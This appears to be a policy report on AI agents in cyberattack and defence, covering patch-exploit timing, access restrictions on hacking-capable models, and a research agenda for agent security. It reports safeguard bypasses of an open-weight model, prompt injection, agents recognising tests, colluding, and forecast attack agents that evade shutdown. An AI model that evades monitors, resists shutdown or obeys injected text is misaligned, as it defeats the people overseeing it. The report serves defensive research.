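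The number of flaws also matters, though less when each exposure is short. If a company's software gets a patch for an exploitable flaw every ten days and each flaw leaves the company exposed for 13 days, it has an average of 1.3 open flaws at any time. Doubling the number of flaws would raise that average to 2.6. If each exposure lasted one day, the same doubling would raise the average only from 0.1 to 0.2.

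The model doesn't account for the fact that an exposed company may never be attacked, or that a flaw may be trivial or sit behind other protections. It assumes that a working patch exists, although maintainers haven't yet fixed most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to them. It also leaves out what happens after a break-in, when a security team may still catch the intruder.

### How quickly can agents exploit a patch?

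In June 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could turn software patches into working exploits. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model built eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches and another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows. The slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours. Microsoft doesn't publish that source code, so the result weakens the advantage defenders get from keeping code private. Anthropic says its public models could also build exploits with their safeguards off, though fewer.

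Few attackers had access to Mythos Preview, so *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The researchers gave it fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet delivered to users. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

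A user who installed every update on the day it came out would still have been exposed, because the fix was public before the update existed. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). That precaution helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the repaired code. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping the fixes themselves private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which may still be too slow.

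The experiment is a limited guide to real attacks. The researchers spent more than $100,000, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attacks on Chrome failed despite comparable spending. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more.

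Some real attackers are just as fast. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in another program, Marimo, in under ten hours. But those are extreme cases. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An organisation that patches within 14 days of publication would have patched at least half of those flaws before their first known exploitation in both periods.

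### More than 100,000 flaws

VulnCheck's count of publicly recorded vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

That steady share is less reassuring than it sounds, because the number of exploited flaws has roughly kept pace as the total doubled. It reached 1,363, whereas 1.4% of the 2025 total would be about 670. If AI were finding only trivial flaws that attackers ignore, the share should have fallen by about half.

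The share of flaws exploited could still rise, because many of the flaws are new. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 records in the first eight months of the year. Roughly two in five of the flaws recorded by mid-November had therefore been public for less than 80 days, the median time attackers took to exploit the flaws they used.

The ratio itself may also be unreliable. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue vulnerability numbers, which raises the number of records without making any software less safe. The count of exploited flaws also depends on who is looking, because attacks that go unnoticed can't be listed.

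The evidence so far on flaws discovered by AI favours defenders. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited only 1% of these flaws by July, and a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Attackers also have to deal with fake AI-written exploits. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) found that these are now common for well-known flaws, and that many repositories advertised as exploits contain no exploit code. But these findings predate the autumn, when the UK's NCSC saw a marked rise in attacks using AI.

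### The PHP flaws of October

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP released emergency fixes for the two critical flaws that security researchers had found with AI models. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write exploits before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

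Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported the feared mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Exploits existed within days, as the argument that agents favor attackers predicts.

Preparation probably helped. Companies such as Cloudflare had protections ready, so some sites still running the old version had, in the model's terms, a partial patch on the first day. Most flaws get far less preparation. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says the system seems to be working, but also cites reports that the people who respond to such emergencies are strained.

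We can't conclude from this case that the danger has passed. Five days is a short time, some intruders stay quiet after getting in, and a website that nobody maintains may keep the flaw for years. Defenders also faced disruption even without a mass attack, because several large organisations restricted their own services.

### Who patches slowly?

Security teams often have to test a patch before installing it to make sure it won't crash their systems, and many fixes require downtime, according to Axios. Downtime is harder to schedule for a hospital or water company, which may have no quiet hour, than for a shop that can restart its website at night. Small organisations may have no one responsible for patching.

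An average patching time obscures how exposed these organisations are. If nine companies install a patch after two days and a tenth takes 120, their average is 13.8 days. If an exploit appears on day ten, applying the model to that average gives an exposure of 3.8 days. But the nine fast companies have already patched by then, and the tenth is exposed for 110 days, so the true average exposure is 11 days.

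The drop in VulnCheck's median time to exploitation from 120 days to 80 affects companies that patch slowly, but not those that patch in two days. A company that takes 120 days to patch would have finished just as exploitation began at the old median, but is exposed for 40 days at the new one.

A recent example is OpenEMR, free software for patient records that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. In November 2026, researchers published more than 100 flaws in it. VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries, and Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours after those flaws received official numbers. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on a total of eight flaws, from 12 internet addresses.

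Attackers targeted only eight of the OpenEMR flaws, a small share, but a clinic that had left one of those eight unpatched would still have been at risk. None of them was in the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by the US agency CISA, so a clinic that patched only what the catalogue listed would have missed all eight.

That is a problem for the usual advice on handling so many vulnerabilities. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that teams should set priorities by evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact, not by severity score alone. A CISA directive from June takes a similar approach and gives US federal agencies as little as three days to fix the worst flaws. Its criteria are whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether an attack could be fully automated and how much control it would give. A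 clinic could assess most of these without waiting for the catalogue, though the directive doesn't apply to it.

### Does restricting access to models help?

AI companies try to give defenders a head start by controlling who can use their most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic also released Mythos Preview first to the defenders in Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

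The head start lasted about five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues consider it, like Mythos Preview, strong at building complete exploits without human help. As a precaution, Z.ai held back the model's weights, the files needed to run it, for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The modelled organisation needs about that long to install one patch.

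Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and none of the same attacks worked on Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals. The exact rate matters little because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The estimate also seems to measure the lag from October rather than from GLM-5.3's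 release in August, when it was only four or five months behind the models it matched. That shorter lag fits both Anthropic's experience and AISI's July estimate of four to seven months.

The lag has since held roughly steady. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model whose weights came out in November matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Even with a steady lag, the models attackers can download keep improving.

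Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the dispute over who should have access irrelevant. That goes too far if the restrictions provide a delay of four to seven months, since a browser maker can find and fix many flaws in that time. But the delay only helps people who can act during it, so it does little for a clinic that wasn't in the programme and won't install the resulting patches until the following year. Registration also shuts out some honest users, including small open-source projects. Open-weight models, by contrast, let defenders run an agent on their own machines without sharing their data with a supplier.

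### Forecasts of highly autonomous attackers

A March 2026 report describes future "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", or HACCAs, which would plan and carry out whole campaigns against well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. To qualify, an agent would need at least the capability of a sophisticated criminal group, meaning it could carry out an operation that would take ten experienced hackers several months and up to $1 million. It would also have to keep itself running by obtaining computing power and money, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown.

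The report suggested 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such systems become feasible. It extrapolated from METR's and AISI's time horizons, assuming METR's would keep doubling every seven months and AISI's every eight. Both have since grown faster than that.

METR's horizon, which was about one working week in November 2026, allows a crude update of the forecast. Three months of work for one person is about 13 weeks, or 3.7 doublings away, and three months for ten people is about 130 weeks, or seven doublings away. At the latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach the first around the start of 2028 and the second around the start of 2029. By this estimate, the early part of the forecast has held up well, and 2030 looks late.

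However, the calculation covers only part of the definition. A campaign against people who fight back is very different from a software task, and even AISI's hardened network had no security team. There is even less evidence that agents could support themselves, since OpenAI paid to run the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The report groups possible countermeasures into four layers:

| Layer | Aim | Examples |
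|---|---|---|
| Delay | Keep these abilities from malicious users for longer | Protecting model weights, restricting access |
| Defend | Leave attackers fewer ways in | Safer AI-written code, automated patching |
| Detect | Notice offensive agents at work | Decoy systems, shared warnings |
| Disrupt | Stop an operation under way | Cutting off computing power and money |

The exposure model covers only delay, which makes exploits arrive later, and defence, which includes installing patches sooner. Detection and disruption limit what an attacker can do while a system is exposed, so they matter most to organisations that can't patch quickly.

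### Should detection come first?

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argued in May that governments should prioritize detection. The other layers depend on it, they say, because nobody can remove an intruder or shut down its computers without noticing it first. Policymakers also need detection to learn how common attacks by agents are. Researchers know very little about what such attacks look like from the victim's side.

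Arithmetic supports the claim that even modest improvements in detection could help defenders a lot. If each of an attack's 32 steps has an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, the attacker gets through unnoticed about 52% of the time. At 10% per step, that falls to about 3%. Real steps aren't independent, though, and an agent that knows how to avoid one alarm may avoid them all.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacks to become harder to detect. An agent can vary its methods, so a description of one attack may not match the next. Attackers can also spread their requests across several companies' models or strike many sectors at once, while the organisations that share warnings mostly work within one sector or country. The researchers therefore propose decoys designed for agents, verifiable identities for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, and an international exchange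 where AI and cloud companies would share what they observe.

The case for such systems is strong for governments and AI companies, which can pay for them and learn from attacks on many victims. It is weaker for a single organisation with known vulnerabilities, since the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. A clinic with one part-time administrator would do better to switch on automatic updates, because an alert might go unread until the administrator's next shift.

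## What should a research agenda on agent security cover?

The most pressing research problem in agent security is probably how to turn a request in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce, because several other defences depend on such rules. A full agenda would also cover better tests, agent identity, groups of agents, agents built for attack and incident reporting. Researchers and companies have published several agendas since 2025. They overlap a good deal, but few rank the problems.

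### Six published agendas

One of the six, *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), came out of a 2025 workshop held by RAND, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and the security company Palo Alto Networks. It turns the discussions into 38 tasks and labels 12 of them purely as engineering needs, which suggests that about a third of the work depends more on building things than on making new discoveries.

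*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day horizon scan, an exercise for spotting future risks, that brought 30 experts to Valencia in March. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) sets out eleven research directions. The other three agendas are part of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* and the Frontier Model Forum's brief.

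| Agenda | Who wrote it, and how | What it puts first | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols and colleagues, June 2025 | Industry and academic researchers, at a workshop | No order, but stresses a shared test environment | Which tasks matter most and who should do them |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, May 2026 | Security researchers from companies and universities, using eleven real attacks | Separating instructions from data, checkable policies, tracking data | Making models honest or accurate; attackers' own agents |
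| *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025, revised April 2026 | A large group led from Oxford, trying to anticipate threats | No formal order, but starts with the design of shared environments | Most of the security of single agents |
| Jenkins and colleagues, July 2026 | Experts from universities, industry and government, in group discussions | No order among responsibility, consent, oversight and recovery | Agents built to break into systems |
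| Lotfi and Karim, August 2026 | Academics in Indiana and Texas, in a short "vision" paper | Judging whole sequences of actions | Full solutions, deliberately; attackers' own agents |
| Frontier Model Forum, June 2026 | An association of AI developers, after talks with security experts | No order among seven open questions | Attackers' use of agents, deliberately |

The authors' backgrounds explain some of the differences between the agendas. The horizon scan focused on users' security and privacy, so a quarter of its themes concern consent. The Forum's members sell agents and worry about approval steps that annoy customers. Agreement between the agendas is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the authors know each other's work. Christian Schroeder de Witt, who led the multi-agent agenda, also contributed to the 2025 workshop report.

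Only Nichols and colleagues devote a main part of their agenda to defending against agents built for attack. That looks like a serious gap in the other agendas now that the UK's NCSC has reported a marked rise in attacks using such agents.

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, found only three papers on securing agents that run code and calls this the most critical underexplored area. That count probably understates what engineers know, since decades of research on sandboxes never mention agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) suggests a better way to find gaps, which is to ask what researchers have tested for each threat and how mature the evidence is.

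### What would it mean to separate instructions from data?

A model that reliably ignored strangers' instructions would resist many prompt injections, but researchers have no agreed definition of what that requires. Older security research suggests a strict one. Let T(r, d) be the sequence of tools an agent calls when its user's request is r and the outside text it reads is d. The agent keeps the two separate if

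T(r, d) = T(r, d′)

for every request r and any two texts d and d′. Outside text could then change what the agent writes, but never which tools it calls. Li and colleagues give a rule of this kind as an example of what a sandbox could enforce.

This definition is too strict for many useful agents. The invoice agent should search for a discount after reading that a customer disputes a bill, and a coding agent should follow the installation guide for a program it needs. The definition is also too weak, because a stranger's email could supply the wrong bank account number without changing the sequence of tools.

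*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out another gap: manipulation through data that contains no instructions. If someone fills the web with false reviews of a product, an agent researching that product may recommend it.

A looser definition would require only that every action, including its details, belong to the set A(r) of actions that the user's request r authorises. The agent could then search for the discount but not forward the inbox. But somebody would have to work out A(r) from the user's words.

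Web browsers handle a similar problem fairly well. They run code from many sites, but they track which address each piece came from and can confine it. Agents usually lack a reliable record of who wrote a passage, and they have no dependable way to carry out an instruction with reduced permissions.

Li and colleagues describe a promising training method that gives the model a separate internal marking for words from each kind of source. This may make injections less likely to work, but it can't guarantee that they fail, because the model has to learn the distinction. Existing tests are also a poor measure of security, because many use trivial conflicts between instructions, such as whether to write in capitals.

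The research would succeed if it produced a definition that permits the discount search and rules out the stranger's bank account, and a working agent that provably meets it. The proof would have to cover text the designers had never seen, including instructions hidden in pictures or sound.

### "Send the report to the team, but nothing confidential"

A reference monitor can enforce only a policy written in precise terms, and users rarely speak that way. Suppose a manager tells her agent: "Send the report to the team, but nothing confidential." A colleague would probably understand her. A program needs more help:

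| Her words | What a program can check | What somebody has to define first |
|---|---|---|
| "Send" | Whether the agent called the email tool | Whether sharing a link counts as sending |
| "the report" | The file's name and version | Which draft she means, and whether it includes comments and hidden spreadsheet columns |
| "to the team" | Whether each address is on a list | Which list, and whether contractors belong on it |
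| "but" | Nothing | Whether to cut the confidential parts or hold back the whole report |
| "nothing" | Whether a passage copies a marked one word for word | Whether the ban covers facts that readers could work out from other figures |
| "confidential" | Whether a passage has a label | What makes information confidential, and from whom |

Once she or her company has settled these points, the policy might look like this:

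```
allow send_email(recipients, file) only if
    file is "Q3 report, version 4"
    and every recipient is on the list "product team"
    and no passage in file has the label "confidential"
```

A program can check every line, but the last line tests for a label, which is only a stand-in for confidentiality. The monitor will allow the agent to send a paragraph about planned redundancies if nobody has labelled it. If someone typed the report into an old template marked "confidential", the monitor will block it even though it is harmless.

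A language model could read the report and look for unlabelled secrets. The safest design would let the model add labels but never remove them. An attacker who fooled the model could then make it miss an unlabelled secret, but could not make it release a passage that a person had marked.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a demanding standard for a correct translation. The request N and the policy P must agree about every action a in every situation s that can arise:

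N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s

Nobody can completely check whether a policy matches a request, because the request is ambiguous. The paper therefore divides the problem into three parts. First, someone has to define what terms such as "team" and "confidential" refer to in a given company. Second, researchers have to find restricted forms of requests and policies that a program can compare reliably. Third, there has to be a known limit on how far the translator's policy can stray from the request, even when the manager adds to the request partway through, for example with "Copy in the client too."

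A policy that permits too much is usually worse than one that blocks too much. If a large company's agents handle 10,000 requests a day and the translator writes an overly permissive policy for 0.1% of them, even a perfect monitor will enforce ten faulty policies a day. A convincing study would show that the rate of such errors is below a low upper limit, using requests from people who did not help build the translator. The translator should also ask for clarification when an important word is undefined. The manager would probably accept one question about contractors, but not six about every email.

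Nichols and colleagues propose a shared classification of agents' actions, for example by whether they cost money or can be undone. That would help define "send", but the meaning of "confidential" would still depend on the company. Li and colleagues suggest giving agents roles, as companies do with employees, and limiting the total risk an agent may take. Roles are easier to maintain than thousands of separate permissions, but they can't determine whether a particular paragraph is secret.

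### Following information through a model

Any method of tracking data through a model has to avoid label explosion, in which everything soon counts as sensitive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to label data more precisely.

Researchers could measure how much an output reveals about each document, but even small amounts can matter. A four-digit PIN contains only about 13 bits of information, less than a computer typically uses to store two letters.

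Researchers could also remove one document at a time, run the model again and see whether its actions change. With ten documents this takes ten extra runs, and it can still miss a leak. If two documents contain the same password, removing either one may change nothing. Testing every combination of the ten documents would take 1,024 runs.

The third option is to trace the information inside the model, which depends on progress in understanding how models work. For all three options, researchers have to decide how much text each label should cover. Labelling each message or website as a whole is practical, but a single email may contain both a lunch invitation and a salary, which may need different labels.

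A good method would remove most unnecessary labels and keep missed leaks at or below a stated rate, even when an attacker knew how the method worked. In practice, an agent should complete nearly as many tasks with its data rules on as with them off. CaMeL fell well short of this on banking tasks.

### Harmless steps that add up

Even without an attacker, an agent can break a rule through a series of actions that are each permissible. Lotfi and Karim give two examples. In the first, an agent that manages capacity on a 5G mobile network gradually lowers the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Each change passes its own check, but the network then misses the deadline for restoring that service. In the second, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges for good reasons, and together these break a rule about how long patients must stay under observation.

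As a simplified example, suppose emergency services have 30% of a network's capacity and must never have less than 20%. An agent may move up to two percentage points of capacity at a time. If it takes two points from emergency services six times, they are left with 18%. A check on the size of each move would approve all six, but a check on the running total would block the sixth.

Detecting a violation is easy once somebody has expressed the right rule in numbers. It is much harder when the rule is buried in a long technical standard or depends on what happened last week. A monitor that follows only one agent will also miss a violation that takes six moves if three agents each make two of them.

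Most current guards judge one action at a time. Some can enforce rules about sequences of actions, but people have to write those rules by hand, and programs that extract rules from standards can't guarantee that the rules are complete or faithful to the standards. Testers can't try every sequence either, since an agent with 20 tools can make about ten trillion different sequences of ten calls.

Researchers would succeed if they derived a monitor from a written standard and showed that it stops forbidden sequences its designers never tested, without stopping much legitimate work. They would first need suitable test tasks, because most agent benchmarks contain no concrete policy, according to Lotfi and Karim.

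### Tests against attackers who adapt

A company choosing an agent needs to know whether a low attack success rate will last once attackers adapt to the agent's defences. Nasr and colleagues showed that fixed attacks are a poor guide to this. Li and colleagues want tests in which attackers change their methods in response to the defence and try to disrupt a whole workflow, not just a single reply.

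Participants in the 2025 workshop repeatedly asked for a standard test environment that any developer could use. It would imitate systems where agents work, such as company networks, phones and power grids. Accurate copies of power-grid control systems are hard to obtain, so few developers could build such an environment alone.

A standard environment makes results comparable, but developers can optimise their agents for it. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) warns that this can defeat a benchmark's purpose, and leaves open how to evaluate agents that surpass human abilities. It might be better to standardise the attackers' resources. Each test team would get the same budget, number of attempts and knowledge of the defence, but would write new attacks. The team would also have to report how many harmless tasks the agent completed, since an agent could resist every attack by refusing every task.

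Jenkins and colleagues add that agents may recognise a test and behave differently, and that updates or new tools can make an old result misleading. They therefore favour continuous auditing over one-off certificates, although the methods for doing so at scale are at an early stage.

The best evidence that a test works would be a successful prediction. If one team measures a 2% attack success rate in March, an independent team with the same resources should find roughly the same rate for the same system in September.

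### Identity, and taking permission back

When an agent requests a file, the server should be able to check which person authorised the request, which other agents passed it on and whether the permission is still valid. Google's Agent2Agent protocol does not carry that history, so each agent can identify only its immediate caller. Established internet standards already support signed chains of delegation and login tokens that a thief can't reuse. Lotfi and Karim attribute the problem to agent protocols that make these protections optional. Fixing that is mainly a job for standards bodies.

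Withdrawing permission is a harder research problem. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a restaurant its user's home address while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries elsewhere, but the first restaurant still has the address. If the user withdraws consent halfway through a larger task, another agent may carry on because it was never told.

Permissions that expire quickly would help. If they last ten minutes, a withdrawn permission stops working within ten minutes even if nobody passes on news of the withdrawal. But 1,000 agents working around the clock would need 144,000 renewals a day, and a failure in the renewal service would stop them all. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions for one task and revoking them immediately afterwards, which is awkward for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every morning.

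Nichols and colleagues also want permissions that stop working if someone tampers with the agent. But an agent's memory changes whenever it runs, so designers would have to decide which changes count as tampering.

A successful system would ensure that every service rejects a withdrawn permission within a stated time, even if one agent in the chain were hostile. No system can recall copied data, but the system should at least show the user who received it.

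### Guarantees for groups of agents

Neither testing each agent separately nor monitoring the agents' messages can show that a group is secure, so *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* recommends restricting their environment to limit the harm they could do even if nobody detected their collusion.

A spending limit is a simple example. If 50 purchasing agents share an account that blocks spending above £5,000 a day, they can't spend more than that from it, whatever they say to each other. Secrets are harder to protect this way because a single short message may be enough to leak one.

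Groups of agents can also fail without a hostile member. Several heating controllers in one building may react to each other and alternately heat and cool the same rooms. Designers would have to test the controllers together to prevent this.

Finding the agent responsible for a failure is another open problem. Game theorists have methods for dividing credit among players, but applying them to agents usually means assuming that the agents share a known goal and take part honestly, whereas a hostile agent could make another agent appear responsible.

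The ideal result would be a theorem of the form "if every agent meets condition X and the environment enforces limit Y, the harm cannot exceed Z", with limits that still let the agents do useful work together. For investigations, success would mean reliably identifying the culprit in experiments where it tries to hide.

### Recovering a compromised agent

After an agent is hijacked, its owner needs to know when she can trust it and its memory again. The US research programme TrojAI spent millions over six years on detecting deliberately corrupted models. Nichols and colleagues report that it had some success, but that its methods needed prior knowledge of the examples involved and did not yet extend to the most advanced models.

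An owner could avoid carrying poisoned memories from one job to the next by starting each job with a fresh copy of a checked template, but she would lose whatever the agent had learned about her customers. Researchers could try to remove the poisoned memories and keep the useful ones. To test a method, they could plant false memories in an agent, have someone else restore it, and check whether it then behaves like a copy that was never attacked.

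### Recognising an offensive agent

Shopping agents, research agents, authorised security testers and attackers' agents can all look alike to a website. Nichols and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers could hardly build a detector for agents that did not yet fully exist. This is less of an obstacle now that researchers can study the offensive frameworks attackers used in autumn 2026.

Researchers could run such agents in a sandbox and record which tools they use, in what order and how often. An attacker can't easily avoid using tools, but can change the order or slow down. An agent might also be able to spread an attack over months, which few human attackers would do. Nichols and colleagues therefore propose research into how stealthy agents can become, as well as decoy systems that attract them.

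Attackers' agents are probably rare among a site's visitors, so false alarms are likely to be a major obstacle to detecting them, as they are in security operations centres. Reliable identities for agents would help, because a site could set aside the honest agents it recognised and examine the rest.

A useful detector would have to recognise a family of offensive agents it had never encountered and raise few enough false alarms that legitimate agents could keep using the site.

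### Sharing reports of incidents

In 2025, Nichols and colleagues found that there was little incentive and no requirement to report attacks on AI systems to public databases. They proposed an independent international body that would assign standard identifiers to newly discovered agents and define a common vocabulary for malicious behaviour. Its reports would have to reach model developers as well as security teams, because fixing the problem may require retraining a model rather than patching software.

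In the July breach of Hugging Face, a shared channel might have connected that company's observations with OpenAI's sooner.

Useful reports need detailed logs, which may contain medical records or private conversations. Jenkins and colleagues suggest logs with several levels of access. Most readers might learn only that an agent opened a patient's file, while an authorised investigator could see what was in it.

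One measure of success would be whether two victims of the same agents could find out within hours that their incidents were connected. Researchers also need to know how many agents are in use, because fifty incidents a year would be alarming among 10,000 agents but much less so among 10 million.

### Which problems should come first?

Ideally, funders would start with the problems that cause the most harm, but there are too few incident reports to rank problems that way. They could instead rank problems by how many other solutions depend on solving each one.

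Policy translation does well on this test because other solutions depend on it. The looser definition of separating instructions from data needs a set of authorised actions, data tracking needs a definition of what is confidential, and a monitor for sequences needs a rule to enforce. Adaptive tests are just as important, because without them nobody can tell whether any of these solutions works. If research money is limited, policy translation and adaptive tests seem the best places to start.

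Lotfi and Karim call containing whole sequences "perhaps the most fundamental challenge". They have a good case in telecommunications and healthcare, which already have detailed written standards. An ordinary office may not have written rules yet, so policy translation has to come first there.

Research on agent security should cover more than training. Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones, which is a reasonable argument for spending most of the money on training if the concern is hijacking. But training a model to resist every injection would not establish whether a manager's team includes contractors, or prove to another company's server who authorised a request.

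Some of the work doesn't have to wait for research. Protocols could make existing identity protections mandatory. Nichols and colleagues also say that logs an agent can't rewrite can be built with known techniques.

### Who should pay, and what should they publish?

The 2025 workshop's organisers left open which security-critical tasks companies would neglect. The table gives a rough answer, based on who would gain from each result and how an attacker might use it.

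| Problem | Would companies pay for it? | Would publication help attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | Yes for training methods, less for definitions and proofs | Little |
| Policy translation | Yes for their own products, less for a shared vocabulary | Little |
| Tracking data | Partly, if it makes agents more useful | Little, if the method is sound |
| Sequences of actions | Yes in regulated industries | Little |
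| Adaptive tests | Yes for private tests, less for public ones | Yes, if the results include working attacks |
| Identity and revocation | Yes, but perhaps in incompatible forms | Little |
| Groups of agents | Mostly within one company's products | Somewhat, especially methods of collusion |
| Recovery | Yes, since customers want their agents back | Little |
| Recognising offensive agents | Yes, as a product to sell | Yes, because attackers could avoid the known signs |
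| Incident reporting | Rarely, since other companies gain most | Somewhat, if flaws remain unpatched |

The case for public money is strongest for work that one organisation pays for and everyone benefits from, such as the shared test environment, incident reporting and tests that small developers can use for free. The same is true of open protocols. Nichols and colleagues expect competition to produce incompatible protocols and give companies little incentive to put security first.

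Governments already fund some of this work. US research and defence agencies and a gift from Google partly supported several researchers who worked on *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. The Spanish government paid for the horizon scan with EU funds.

Research on stealth and adaptive attacks is the hardest to publish responsibly, because defenders need to know what is possible but a working method could also help criminals. A reasonable compromise is to publish how often an attack succeeded and what kind of safeguard failed, and to share the working attack only with affected developers until they have fixed the problem. Outsiders then can't fully check the result. Definitions, identity protocols and policy languages should be public from the start, since attackers will eventually learn how they work and other researchers may find the mistakes first.

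### Can research keep pace with deployment?

Research lags behind attackers' use of agents. In June 2025, Nichols and colleagues described fully autonomous offensive agents as still in the prototype phase. By November 2026, attackers were using agentic frameworks against real organisations, though it was unclear how much of the work people still did.

A doctoral project takes roughly three years. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. The trend may well slow down, but a test designed around today's agents would probably still be out of date before the student graduated. A spending limit or an identity protocol should last longer because neither depends on how capable the model is.

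AI can also speed up the research. *Rising From the Ashes* argues that agents may revive security strategies that people had abandoned as impractical. Formal verification, mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, seems a good candidate. Engineers apply it to only a small share of software because it takes so much effort, and agents could do much of that work. But someone still has to decide what the specification should include. A proof that a program protects text labelled "confidential" would not cover an unlabelled paragraph about redundancies.

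Companies can use agents before all these problems are solved if they limit the agents to tasks they can already secure. The manager's company could let her agent send files only from a folder that contains nothing secret, and only to a fixed list of colleagues. Existing software can enforce both rules, and the company could relax them as better methods arrive.
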